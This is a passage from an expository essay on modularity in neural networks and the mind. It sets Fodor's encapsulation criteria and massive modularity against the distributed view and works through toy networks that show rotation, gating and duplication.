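Varying the size of the lesion can also help show whether a module has a sharp boundary. In the gradual network, function A loses 10 times as much as function B if we remove only unit 1, 4.5 times as much if we remove the first three units, and 2.7 times as much if we remove the first five. In the sharp network, the ratio is 9 in all three cases. When Han and colleagues enlarged the ablated set in Qwen2.5-32B from 0.05% to 5% of neurons, the ratio of losses within a domain to losses in other domains fell from 12.9 to 2.6. This resembles the gradual network, but sharp boundaries could also produce it if each module contained far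 fewer than 5% of the neurons, because the larger sets would then include many neurons from outside the module. Ablating neurons in small batches down the ranking would help distinguish these explanations, since selectivity should drop abruptly at a sharp boundary.

The gradual network also lacks any interaction between its units. In a module of the kind Simon described, the units depend on one another more than on units outside the module. To test this, a researcher can remove two units separately and then together. If the joint loss differs from the sum of the separate losses, the units interact. A module's boundary would appear as large interactions within a group of units and small ones between that group and the rest of the network. The network's output scores are a better measure here than accuracy, which cannot fall below a floor and may therefore make units seem to interact when they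 don't.

Even a sharp boundary would not show that the mechanisms on either side can change separately. To show this, a researcher would have to set one group to many different values, including large ones, or retrain it for a new task, and check that the other function's output scores stay the same. In the network with signals $p$ and $q$, this test would reveal the link that the damage matrix does not show.

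Chater rejects double dissociation as a general principle for inferring modules, but points out that even a single dissociation can be powerful evidence if whole classes of model cannot reproduce it. For example, some patients can read familiar words but not invented ones, which is hard to reproduce in some network models of reading.

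## Modules of the mind: Fodor's theory and massive modularity

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor characterised mental modules by nine features. Selective damage is one of them, but he gave more weight to restrictions on the information a module can use while it does its job. A part of a network can do well on every test described so far and still not be a module in this sense.

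### Fodor's nine features

Fodor argued that the mind's input systems are modular and its central systems are not. Input systems, such as vision and language comprehension, use signals from the senses to identify what is in front of a person or what someone has said. Central systems use the results to form beliefs and make decisions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains the features of a module roughly as follows:

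- Domain specificity: it deals with a narrow subject matter, such as faces.
- Mandatory operation: it runs whether or not the person wants it to.
- Limited central accessibility: the person cannot report its intermediate steps.
- Speed: it takes about half a second or less.
- Informational encapsulation: it cannot draw on information held elsewhere in the mind.
- Shallow outputs: it may identify something as a dog, but not as a proton.
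- Fixed neural architecture: it has its own circuitry in the brain.
- Characteristic breakdown: damage can impair it and spare other systems.
- Characteristic development: it matures in much the same order and at the same pace in everyone.

A system counts as a module if it has most of these features to an appreciable degree. Encapsulation matters most, partly because it helps explain some of the others. A system that uses less information can be faster because it has less to process. If a person's goals cannot affect the system, it will run whether or not the person wants it to.

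Fodor's standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads on one point inwards and those on the other point outwards. Measuring the lines doesn't make them look equal, because the visual system cannot use what the person has learned.

Encapsulation restricts the information a system can consult, not the inputs it receives. *In Defense of Massive Modularity* (Sperber, 2001) calls this information the system's database. For example, a device that recognises words takes speech sounds as inputs and has a dictionary as its database. Without this distinction, the definition of encapsulation would be trivial, because any information a system consulted would count as one of its inputs.

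### Is perception encapsulated?

The philosopher Jesse Prinz argues that perception and language rarely have the features Fodor attributed to modules. Part of his evidence is that the senses influence each other. In the McGurk effect, people hear "da" when they watch a speaker say "ga" while a recording plays "ba". Fodor's defenders can reply that speech perception is a single module that takes both sounds and lip movements as inputs. This reply works less well for the double flash illusion, in which people see a single flash as two when they hear two beeps, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, no plausible specialised system handles both beeps and flashes.

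Context can also change what people hear. When a cough hides the sound before "eel" in "The _eel is on the axle", listeners hear "wheel". If the sentence ends in "orange" instead, they hear "peel". A dictionary inside the language system cannot explain the difference by itself, since it contains both words.

It is less clear whether beliefs and desires affect perception. In one experiment, people who threw a heavy ball at a target gave larger estimates of its distance than people who threw a light one. The effort may have changed how far away the target looked, or only how people judged the distance. When researchers told participants to report only how far away the target looked, the effect disappeared. Such disputes are hard to settle because psychologists have to infer what a person sees from what the person reports.

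Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer illusion varies with culture, and some hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari are nearly immune to it. This is compatible with encapsulation, which limits the information a system can use while it processes an input, though years of experience may still shape the system. Similarly, training shapes every part of a network, but a part could be encapsulated once the weights are fixed.

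Evidence about the brain counts more clearly against modules having their own dedicated circuitry. A region once thought to serve only face recognition also responds to cars and birds. Michael Anderson argues that the brain reuses most of its regions for several tasks, but he does not think such reuse rules out modules defined by what they do and what information they use. In a neural network, such a module could be a subspace spread over units that also serve other functions.

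### Why Fodor thought belief was not modular

Fodor's argument about central systems rests on two properties of belief formation. Belief formation is *isotropic*, meaning that anything a person knows could bear on anything else. In Fodor's example, botany could constrain astronomy if someone found the connection. It is also *Quinean*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, meaning that the support for a belief depends on properties of the whole belief system, such as its simplicity.

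An encapsulated system cannot consult everything a person knows, so it cannot form beliefs in this way. If modules must be encapsulated, the systems that form beliefs are not modules.

In *So how does the mind work*, a reply to Fodor, Steven Pinker objects that Fodor models belief on science, which is the work of a whole community over millennia and very different from everyday common sense. But Fodor's argument needs only the weaker premise that ordinary beliefs draw on a wide range of knowledge, which is hard to deny.

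Sperber suggests that a collection of modules could achieve much the same result as a general reasoner. Someone who sees a wet street normally infers that it has rained, but not if they remember that the street is washed on the first of each month and that today is the first. Sperber proposes that many modules compete for limited resources, and that the most salient information is the most likely to get them, so no general reasoner has to search the person's memory for these facts. He concedes that this is only a vague line of investigation.

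Fodor thought his conclusion was bad news for cognitive science. He held that science succeeds where it can isolate simple subsystems that behave much the same alone as they do within the whole, a condition close to Simon's near-decomposability. If central systems have no such subsystems, there may be no good way to study them piece by piece.

### Massive modularity

Sperber, Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Peter Carruthers, among others, defend *massive modularity*, the view that the whole mind consists of modules, including the systems for reasoning and planning. *Moderately Massive Modularity* defends a milder version, in which the mind is largely but not wholly modular.

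Massive modularity needs a weaker definition of a module than Fodor's. In his 2006 defence of the view, Carruthers drops encapsulation, speed, shallow outputs and innateness from the definition, and later domain specificity, automatic operation and dedicated circuitry. He keeps only the criteria that damage can impair a module selectively and that other systems cannot access its internal workings. *Modularity in cognition* (2006) bases modularity on functional specialisation instead of Fodor's criteria.

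Carruthers also distinguishes two strengths of encapsulation. A system with *narrow-scope* encapsulation cannot use any information from outside itself, as Fodor required. A system with *wide-scope* encapsulation can use some outside information but not all of it. Fodor's argument about belief doesn't rule out modules with wide-scope encapsulation.

One argument for massive modularity, like Simon's watchmaker argument, starts from how complex systems come into being. Natural selection builds them in small steps, and Carruthers argues that this requires parts that can change independently. Critics reply that many biological traits cannot change this way. An animal's number of lungs, for example, depends on the same mechanisms as its bilateral symmetry. Brain areas also seem limited in how far they can change in size independently of each other. Carruthers nevertheless defends the evolutionary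 case in *The Mind is a System of Modules Shaped by Natural Selection*, using evidence from biology, neuroscience, psychology and artificial intelligence.

Cosmides and Tooby argue that natural selection would have favoured specialised modules because they solve the problems human ancestors faced, such as finding food and mates, faster and more reliably than general systems. The philosopher Richard Samuels doubts this because a few general devices with a library of specialised programs might do as well. In that case, people would have specialised knowledge without specialised machinery.

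Carruthers also argues from computational tractability, the requirement that a mental process finish with the time and energy available. A mind that searched everything it knew before each decision would fail this requirement, so he concludes that the mind's parts must have limited access to information. Samuels replies that a process can have access to all the mind's information as long as it uses only a little of it, just as a reader with access to a whole library can find one book through the catalogue. Even if tractability did require limited access, this would not show that the parts were modules, because a system can be wide-scope encapsulated without being a module.

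People who do well on one kind of high-level task tend to do well on others, which is evidence for more general mechanisms. Defenders of massive modularity can explain this if modules share parts, which Carruthers's definition allows. But the more parts modules share, the less selective we should expect the effects of damage to be.

### How inputs reach the right module

In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor raised what he called the input problem. If every module handles only its own domain, some mechanism has to send each input to the right module. That mechanism must deal with inputs of every kind, so it cannot be domain-specific, and the mind is not entirely modular.

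H. Clark Barrett answers that no router is needed. In his model, systems place their outputs in a shared workspace, and each specialised system responds only to outputs that fit it, as an enzyme binds only to certain molecules. A transformer's residual stream could work in a similar way, since each component's input weights determine what it picks up. *On the input problem for massive modularity* also rejects the claim that massive modularity is self-defeating. It accepts that it is hard to explain how real minds match inputs to processes, but argues that every theory of the mind has this problem.

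### Is the weaker definition trivial?

Fodor complained that if any mechanism with its own function is a module, then every box in a psychologist's flow diagram is one. Sperber replied that massive modularity is not a trivial claim if a module must also be a plausible adaptation with its own evolutionary history. This reply doesn't help with trained networks, because their parts have no evolutionary history.

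Sperber also thinks Fodor's own criterion, encapsulation, is too easy to satisfy, because hardly any mechanism has access to all the information in a system. His example is a device that takes any two beliefs of the form "p" and "if p, then q" and adds the belief "q". It ignores everything else, even strong evidence that q is false, so Sperber considers it a perfect module. Fodor does not, because the device works on any subject. Sperber replies that working on any subject is a matter of which inputs the device accepts, not what information it can consult when processing them. He seems right, and the example shows that a system can be encapsulated without being domain-specific.

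The weaker definition also explains less. In *Modular architectures and informational encapsulation*, Stokes and Bergeron present the choice between definitions as a dilemma for modular theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws on their work to argue that modularity without narrow-scope encapsulation is less able to explain why damage to one system spares another.

Some of this disagreement may be about words. Pietraszewski and Wertz (2022) argue that defenders of massive modularity use "module" to mean a specialised mechanism, while opponents use it to mean an encapsulated one. Egeland (2024) replies that most defenders also require modules to be domain-specific, and that how much of the mind consists of such mechanisms is a substantive question. In a neural network, we can test specialisation and encapsulation separately.

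### Testing a network for encapsulation

To test whether a part of a network is encapsulated, a researcher can hold the part's own inputs fixed, change information elsewhere, and see whether its output stays the same. Let $m(x,z)$ be the part's output, where $x$ is its input and $z$ is the outside information. The part is encapsulated with respect to $z$ if

$$
m(x,z) = m(x,z') \quad \text{for every } x,\ z \text{ and } z'.
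$$

Real networks will rarely meet this condition exactly. One way to measure how close they come is to divide the average change in $m$ when only $z$ changes by the average change in $m$ when only $x$ changes. A ratio of zero means complete encapsulation.

Suppose a network estimates the length of a line from a picture and a caption, which may disagree. Let $x$ be the length in the picture, $z$ the length in the caption, $m$ the output of the part that estimates length, and $y$ the network's answer. Compare two networks:

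| | Length estimate | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | $m = x$ | $y = 0.2m + 0.8z$ |
| Network 2 | $m = 0.2x + 0.8z$ | $y = m$ |

If the picture shows a line of length 10 and the caption gives 12, both networks answer 11.6. They give the same answer on every input, but only network 1 has an encapsulated length estimate. If we change the caption from 10 to 12, network 1's estimate stays at 10, while network 2's rises from 10 to 11.6. If $x$ and $z$ vary by the same amount, the ratio is 0 for network 1 and 4 for network 2. Psychologists struggled to draw this distinction between seeing and judging in the ball-throwing experiment. In a network, researchers can record the estimate directly if they know which activations carry it.

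Researchers also have to decide before the test what counts as the part's input. If they count everything it receives, every part passes, because the same inputs always produce the same output. The outside information should also be relevant to the part's task and change something else in the network. For example, a part that estimates length has not passed a serious test if the caption it ignores is about the weather, or if the network never processed the caption.

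Even a good result covers only the values tested. A system may have access to information that it doesn't use, as Samuels's library example shows. Inspecting the weights can sometimes settle the matter, because if there is no path from the caption to the length estimate, no caption can change the estimate.

But a part of a network can form a neat cluster in the weight graph without being encapsulated. In the earlier example of a unit that switches on when its total input exceeds 1, a weak link from another block was enough to change the output. A part can also be encapsulated despite strong links from outside. If two outside units always carry the same value and connect to the part with weights of 5 and −5, their effects cancel.

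A selective response shows which inputs activate a part of a network, but not whether that part is encapsulated in Fodor's sense. For example, a group of units might respond only to faces, but respond more strongly to them when a caption mentions a person. These units would be domain-specific but not encapsulated, because their response also depends on the caption.

Double dissociation doesn't establish encapsulation either. The earlier network with signals $p$ and $q$ showed a perfect double dissociation, yet a large enough change in either signal made the other signal's function fail. Conversely, an early stage that detects edges may be fully encapsulated, but damaging it could impair every function that relies on edges.

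None of these findings alone is therefore evidence of a module in Fodor's full sense. A researcher who found all of them would still need to test for encapsulation.

### Encapsulation in transformers

The residual stream gives every layer access to whatever earlier layers have written to it. In a left-to-right language model, attention also lets a layer take information from earlier tokens. The architecture therefore doesn't prevent a grammar component in a late layer from using what earlier layers have computed about arithmetic or people's feelings.

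Training could still produce encapsulation, because a component responds only to the directions its input weights pick out, and not to information written in perpendicular directions. Rescaling the stream complicates this slightly. Removing one contribution enlarges the others, so a component's input can change even though no other component has written anything new in the direction it reads. An encapsulation test should therefore allow for small changes like these or hold the length of the stream fixed.

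The architecture does prevent a layer from using the results of later layers, except through text the model has already generated. For example, layer 10 cannot use knowledge stored in layer 30. Every layer below the last is therefore wide-scope encapsulated, even in an untrained transformer. This makes wide-scope encapsulation almost useless as a test of what a transformer has learned, and supports Sperber's complaint that such criteria are too easy to satisfy.

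A limited search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found no direct test of narrow-scope encapsulation in a trained network. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) addresses the related question of whether mechanisms are separate, but separate mechanisms can still exchange information.

The language models that Han and colleagues studied look a little like Fodor's picture of the mind. Among the most important neurons for each task, only those for language appear in the early layers, while those for reasoning are concentrated in the middle and late layers. Han and colleagues suggest that the models parse the text in the early layers and then reason about the result. Ablating language neurons also harmed performance on the language tasks far more than ablating neurons for other domains did. But the reasoning neurons may have had nothing relevant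 to contribute to the language tasks, and the researchers measured the models' final answers, not the output of the language neurons.

A more direct test could use a word like "sheep", which is the same in the singular and plural. "The sheep by the gate" could follow either "The farmer owns one sheep" or "The farmer owns forty sheep". A model that uses the preceding sentence should predict "is" after the first and "are" after the second. If the model's prediction changes but the neurons that determine agreement within a sentence give the same output in both cases, that would be evidence that these neurons are encapsulated. If their output changes too, they are using information from outside the sentence.

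## The distributed view: many units for each function, many functions for each unit

Every account so far rests on the assumption that a network has parts, and is about what makes them separate. On the distributed view there may be no such parts, because each function involves many units and each unit serves many functions. The case for this view is largely about efficiency. A network with shared units can represent more, generalise better and survive damage better than one with separate units for each function, so we should expect training to favour sharing.

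### Overlapping patterns

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) is the classic statement of the distributed view. It contrasts local representations, in which each thing has its own unit, with distributed representations, in which each thing is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns.

Suppose 10,000 units have to record the position of a dot in a square. A local code assigns each unit one cell of a 100-by-100 grid, so a dot that crosses from one side to the other passes through 100 distinguishable positions. *Coarse coding* gives each unit a large circular zone that overlaps many others. The set of active units changes whenever the dot enters or leaves a zone, so the number of distinguishable positions is about twice the number of zones on the dot's path. If each zone's radius is a tenth of the square's side and the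 centres lie at random, the path crosses about 2,000 zones. This gives about 4,000 positions, 40 times as many as the local code, even though each unit responds to about 3% of the square instead of 0.01%.

In general, if a feature has $k$ dimensions and there are $n$ units with zones of radius $r$, the accuracy is proportional to $n r^{k-1}$. In Hinton and colleagues' example, an edge in three-dimensional space has six dimensions, so doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate. But coarse coding fails when features crowd together, because two nearby dots activate mostly the same units. As a rule of thumb, the zones should be no wider than the typical gap between dots.

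Overlap also produces generalisation. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, training changes the weights leading from the units that are active for chimpanzees. Many of these units are also active for gorillas, so the network now predicts that gorillas like onions too. The same overlap limits causal modularity, because it prevents an editor from changing one belief alone. Further training can undo some of the sharing. If the network later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the new weight changes confine the fact to the units that distinguish chimpanzees from other apes.

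Hinton and colleagues damaged a small network that had learned the arbitrary meanings of 20 three-letter words. Its middle layer had 20 units, each involved in many words. The intact network was right 99.9% of the time. With one middle unit missing, it made 140 errors in 10,000 tests. These errors were typically spread over several words, whereas a network with one unit per word would have lost one word completely. In 83 of the errors, the network produced exactly the meaning of another word.

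They then added noise to every connection of the middle units, which reduced accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%, and retrained the network. It relearned much faster than it had first learned. Accuracy improved substantially even on words left out of the retraining, although words and meanings were paired at random. They regard this recovery as a signature of distributed representation, because a network with a separate unit for each word would not show it.

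They still expected completely different kinds of thing, such as mental images and sentence structures, to have separate modules, with distributed representations inside each. Their network shows how units can be shared within one kind of task, but not that arithmetic and grammar would share units in the same way.

### Can a distributed state have parts?

A thought that is a pattern over many units may still have parts, such as one for each person it is about. Supporters and critics of connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with neural networks, long disputed whether such a pattern can have parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They explained this by supposing that both thoughts contain the same parts in different arrangements, as the two sentences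 do.

Spreading a representation over many units does not supply such constituents. A pattern over a thousand units may mean "John loves Mary" even though no part of it means anything. They argued that having features such as "John as agent" and "Mary as patient" is not enough either. Suppose someone believes that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally. The features are then John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates and Sally-patient. The belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary has the same features. Adding a feature for every combination would remove the ambiguity but require about as many features as there are sentences.

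They accepted that a network could have structured representations. A network can implement a conventional computer, but they thought that such a network tells us only about the hardware of the mind. *Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) summarises the dilemma: connectionist models either associate unstructured representations, and so explain little of cognition, or merely implement a theory that already has structured representations.

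Paul Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* sets out the tensor product as a general method for binding roles to their fillers. Each unit multiplies one feature of a role by one feature of whatever fills it, and the network adds up the results for all the roles.

A layer of four units is enough for a small example. Let John be (1, 1) and Mary (1, −1), and let the agent role be (1, 1) and the patient role (1, −1). Multiplying each entry for the person by each entry for the role gives (1, 1, 1, 1) for John as agent and (1, −1, −1, 1) for Mary as patient. Their sum, (2, 0, 0, 2), represents John acting on Mary. Mary acting on John is (2, 0, 0, −2).

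To find the agent, later layers add the first two activations, add the last two, and halve both results. For (2, 0, 0, 2), this gives (1, 1), which is John. Subtracting within each pair instead of adding gives the patient, (1, −1), which is Mary. If we silence the fourth unit, both answers become (1, 0), halfway between John and Mary. But if we subtract the pattern (1, 1, 1, 1), the agent disappears and the patient remains exactly as it was. The state is distributed over the units, and it still has two parts that we can change separately. (Two sentences in the same four units would again be ambiguous, so each would need roles of its own.)

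Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, argued that Smolensky's solution still did not work. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin had earlier objected that the constituents of a tensor product are not really present when the whole is present, so they cannot cause anything. A written sentence about Mary physically contains the word "Mary", whereas (2, 0, 0, 2) is the sum of many different pairs of patterns, including (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 2).

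As the objection says, the activations alone don't determine how to divide them, but the weights that read them can. If later layers take sums and differences as described, a change along the agent directions changes which agent those layers identify and leaves the patient the same. This may not meet the requirements of Fodor's theory of thought, but it is enough for causal modularity. Anyone who thinks a network has no parts therefore needs an argument beyond the fact that it is distributed.

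### Why units respond to mixtures

One such argument is that some tasks require units that respond to combinations. Hinton and colleagues use strings made of W or L, then I or E, then G or F, of which only WIG and LEG are words. No unit that adds up separate evidence for each letter can recognise them, because WIG and LEG together contain the same letters as WEG and LIG together. Whatever the weights, the two words and the two non-words have the same total score, so the words cannot both be above a threshold with the non-words below it. The problem is easy for a network with units for the combinations WI and LE.

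A neuron that responds to several aspects of a task at once has what neuroscientists call *mixed selectivity*. In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects. Many neurons responded to mixtures of the objects, their order and the type of task. The important mixtures were nonlinear, meaning that a neuron's response to a combination was not the sum of its responses to the separate aspects. Such responses let a simple readout compute many more functions of the same inputs, as the units for WI and LE do. The variety of responses collapsed when the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests that it matters for behaviour.

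Rigotti and colleagues could also decode each aspect of the task from the population after removing single neurons' selectivity for that aspect from the data. This is strong evidence against the idea that each aspect has its own neuron. But because they only recorded activity, their results don't show whether the population divides into directions that one could change separately.

### Three features in two neurons

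Superposition is a stronger argument for the distributed view, because a network that represents more features than it has dimensions can't give each feature its own dimension. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. When features rarely occurred together, the networks represented more features than they had dimensions. When features were common, the networks tended to keep only the most important ones and give each its own perpendicular direction.

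With three features and two neurons, the best arrangement is a triangle:

$$
v_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad v_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad v_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).
$$

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the two activations by the entries of that feature's vector, adds the products and replaces a negative result with zero. If only feature 1 is present, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½, which become 1, 0 and 0. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the final readings are ½, ½ and 0, so the network identifies the right features but underestimates their strength. If all three are present, the vectors cancel and every reading is zero. Like coarse coding, the scheme works only if few features are present at once.

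The table shows how much of its own reading each feature loses, when present alone, if we set one neuron to zero:

| Neuron removed | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| Second | 0% | 75% | 75% |

Removing the second neuron also makes features 2 and 3 indistinguishable, since both become (−½, 0).

Changing the axes doesn't solve the problem, because three features can have independent subspaces only if there are at least three dimensions, and no linear map can turn two dimensions into three. Removing any direction damages at least two features, so we can't delete one and leave the other two intact. We can keep any one feature intact by removing the direction perpendicular to it.

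Even so, superposition on a large scale can leave features nearly separate. Suppose 10,000 features are spread evenly over 1,000 dimensions. If we remove one feature's direction, the other features lose an average of 0.09% of their readings. This fits Simon's description of interactions that are weak but not negligible. If a function uses 100 of these features and we remove all 100 directions, the other features lose an average of about 9%. Superposition is therefore a more serious obstacle to removing a broad ability than to removing a single feature.

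### The same parts in different combinations

Michael Anderson's theory of neural reuse concerns whole brain regions. In his reviews of brain imaging studies, he found that a typical region is active in many kinds of task, and that tasks differ more in which regions work together than in which regions they use. Ten regions can form 120 different groups of three, so a brain can perform many tasks without any region being dedicated to a single task.

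Such reuse doesn't rule out modules, as Anderson accepts. Suppose task A uses regions 1 and 2, task B uses regions 2 and 3, and task C uses regions 1 and 3. Damage to any one region impairs two tasks and spares the third. If each region performs the same operation whenever it is active, the regions are separable parts, and the mistake was to label them by task. Driscoll and colleagues found operations of this kind, shared across tasks, in recurrent networks.

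### Module communities in Llama models

*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) looks for specialised parts in the language models Llama, Llama-Chat and Vicuna. Its "modules" are whole weight matrices, such as the one that computes the queries in a layer's attention heads.

The researchers began with 53 cognitive skills in four categories: memory, executive function, language and social cognition. They used GPT-3.5 to list the skills needed for questions from 174 multiple-choice datasets. For each dataset, they pruned the model and recorded the share of each matrix's weights that remained, lowering this score if pruning changed the model's accuracy. They combined the two sets of results to link skills to matrices, then used a clustering algorithm to group the skills and, separately, the matrices.

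The groups of matrices had significantly different mixtures of skills, but the groups of skills matched the four categories no better than chance, with agreement scores between about −0.05 and 0.08 out of 1. Bhandari and colleagues then fine-tuned the models, training them further on particular datasets. Training only the matrices associated with a dataset's skills changed the weights most but improved accuracy no more than training a random selection of the same size. Training every matrix gave the best results. They concluded that knowledge in these models is distributed, though one sentence of their discussion contradicts their results by calling the skills "more rigidly localized".

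This is evidence against the idea that each skill occupies only a few matrices, but it is weaker evidence against finer divisions. A matrix contains the weights of many neurons or attention heads, so every matrix could contain some specialised neurons. Han and colleagues recovered domains of tasks from small sets of neurons, although they used larger models and different tasks. GPT-3.5's labels may also have blurred the distinctions between skills, because a dataset that needs several skills links all of them to the same matrices.

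The fine-tuning comparison was also demanding, because the random selections used matrices of the same type only one or two layers away, which may do similar work, and training every matrix adjusts many more weights. The test also measures where a model can learn a skill, which may differ from where it already performs that skill. The researchers did not produce a damage matrix by removing each group of matrices and comparing the losses across skills.

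### What a network without modules would look like

The distributed view combines a weak claim, that individual neurons are not modules, with a strong claim, that no division of the network gives modules, whether into neurons, directions or anything else. Coarse coding, mixed selectivity and superposition all support the weak claim. The four-unit layer with John and Mary also fits it, because the layer's neurons mix the two roles. But the layer's directions separate those roles, which refutes the strong claim.

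The strong claim seems to imply that the damage matrix is flat in every basis (every choice of axes), with each removal impairing all functions about equally. Taken literally, this is almost impossible. If two functions each read a single, different direction of a layer, we can remove a direction perpendicular to the first but not to the second. This impairs only the second function, and we can do the reverse to impair only the first. This works even for any two of the three features in the triangle.

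In a more plausible version of the distributed view, each broad function, such as arithmetic or grammar, depends on nearly every direction the layer uses, so any removal would damage it. The amount of damage can differ between functions, but any removal that substantially impairs one function must also substantially impair the others.

Evidence for this version is hard to collect because there are infinitely many bases, and a failed search may have missed the right ones. A matrix full of zeros, like that of the two chains that detect the same edge, doesn't support the claim either. A single division that works on new inputs would refute the claim for the functions tested. Saha and colleagues' subspaces and the selective damage that Han and colleagues found for language in large models are reasons to doubt that it holds in general.

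The retraining experiment by Hinton and colleagues suggests a test that does not require a choice of basis. A researcher could add noise to all of a model's weights, retrain it only on arithmetic, and see whether its grammar recovers. If grammar did not improve at all, the two functions would probably depend on different weights. Recovery would be harder to interpret, because retraining might only have repaired something both functions need, such as the token embeddings. Freezing those shared weights before adding the noise would help to show whether the two functions also share weights elsewhere.

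## Small networks that are modular by one definition only

When two measures of modularity give different results for a trained network, either the definitions differ or one of the measurements is poor. In networks with a handful of units, we can rule out poor measurement because we can calculate every response and every effect of damage exactly. A few such networks are enough to show that none of the three kinds of modularity implies either of the others.

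The double-dissociation score that Saha and colleagues use gives the causal definition a scale. Suppose removing part 1 should impair only function A, and removing part 2 only function B. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be these intended losses, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ the losses each removal causes in the other function. The score is

$$
\max\big(\min(s_1,s_2)-\max(c_1,c_2),\,0\big).
$$

It is 1 if each removal destroys one function and leaves the other intact, and 0 if the larger unintended loss is at least as large as the smaller intended loss.

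### Rotation

This network mixes two inputs in the same way as the earlier layer that represented size and brightness, then separates them again at the outputs:

$$
h_1=\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2},\quad h_2=\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad y_1=\frac{h_1+h_2}{\sqrt2}=x_1,\quad y_2=\frac{h_1-h_2}{\sqrt2}=x_2 .
$$

All eight weights have the same size, about 0.71. Both hidden units have equally strong links to every input and output, so no division of the weight graph gives a Q above zero. Neither unit specialises, since each responds as strongly to $x_1$ as to $x_2$ and affects both outputs equally.

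If the inputs are 6 and 2, setting $h_1$ to zero changes the outputs to 2 and −2. If the inputs are independent with mean zero and equal variance, removing either unit causes a mean squared error of half that variance in each output. All four losses are therefore 0.5, and the score is 0.

As in the earlier layer, the computations for the two outputs are mixed across units but separate along directions. Removing the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ changes the outputs to 0 and 2, and removing $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ changes them to 6 and 0, so the score for directions is 1. The network is causally modular only if we count directions as parts.

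A plain network with $h_1=x_1$ and $h_2=x_2$ gives the same outputs, but it has two separate chains, a Q of 0.5 and perfectly specialised units. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study the family that both networks belong to. In a linear network with weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, replacing $W_1$ with $MW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2M^{-1}$ leaves the outputs unchanged for any invertible matrix $M$.

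Robustness to small random errors in the weights gives no reason to prefer the plain network to the mixed one. Braun and colleagues prove that such errors do the least harm to a two-layer linear network when the summed squares of its hidden activations and of its output weights are small, and a rotation changes neither sum.

This exact rotation would fail with ReLUs, because $h_2$ is negative whenever $x_2$ exceeds $x_1$. But nonlinear networks can still produce the same outputs from very different hidden activations. Braun and colleagues took a ReLU network trained on handwritten digits and adjusted its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images, displayed together, resembled a picture of two elephants. The network's answers on the training set did not change.

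### Gating

Now take a network with one number $x$ between 0 and 10 as input, and a cue $t$ that is 1 for one task and 0 for the other:

$$
a=\text{ReLU}(x+10t-10),\qquad b=\text{ReLU}(x-10t),\qquad y=a-b .
$$

| Cue | $a$ | $b$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t=1$ | $x$ | 0 | $x$ |
| $t=0$ | 0 | $x$ | $-x$ |

Each unit is active in one task and inactive in the other. If we set $a$ to zero, the network can no longer do the first task but still does the second perfectly, and the reverse is true for $b$. Functional and causal modularity both hold, and the score is 1.

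The weight graph does not show this. Both units have links of strength 1 to the input, 10 to the cue and 1 to the output, so they are interchangeable in the graph and no division has a Q above zero. They differ only in the signs of their weights and in $a$'s bias of −10, and the graph omits both.

The clean dissociation depends on using zero ablation rather than mean ablation. If the tasks are equally common and $x$ is uniformly distributed over its range, $a$'s mean activation is 2.5. Mean ablation would therefore change the second task's answer from $-x$ to $2.5-x$, and $a$ would seem to matter for a task in which it is normally inactive. Editing weights is safer here. Doubling $a$'s outgoing weight changes the first task's answer to $2x$ but doesn't affect the second, because the gate still keeps $a$ at zero.

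Gating by a task cue is a common design. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) describes networks in which a task input biases the hidden units towards the representation that the task needs. In an extreme case, *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (Williams, Ryoo and colleagues, 2024) describes a network of 32,000 hidden units with fixed random weights. Only the units' biases were trained, with a separate set for each of seven image-classification tasks. On most of the tasks, the network was nearly as accurate as a fully trained one.

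When they clustered the units by task variance, some clusters were active mainly in one task and others in many. The random weights were the same for every task, so the specialisation had to come from the biases. This establishes functional modularity without a matching structure in the weights. It does not establish causal modularity because, as they point out, a unit's activation can vary greatly during a task without being useful for it.

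Sometimes a network's own weights act as gates. *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units* (2024) reports that single units in a fully connected network came to act as gates for particular tasks when the second layer learned faster than the first and training also regularised its weights. The gating weights changed with the task, so a weight graph drawn during one task would differ from one drawn during another.

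### Duplication

The opposite case needs clear clusters that do not divide the labour. Suppose a network again has to reproduce $x_1$ and $x_2$, and contains two identical blocks with no links between them. Each block has two layers of two units:

$$
\begin{aligned}
p_1&=x_1+x_2, & p_2&=x_1-x_2,\\
p_3&=1.5p_1+0.5p_2=2x_1+x_2, & p_4&=1.5p_1-0.5p_2=x_1+2x_2 .
\end{aligned}
$$

The block adds $(2p_3-p_4)/6$, which equals $x_1/2$, to the first output and $(2p_4-p_3)/6$, which equals $x_2/2$, to the second. With inputs of 6 and 2, each block adds 3 to the first output and 1 to the second, and the blocks' contributions sum to the correct outputs.

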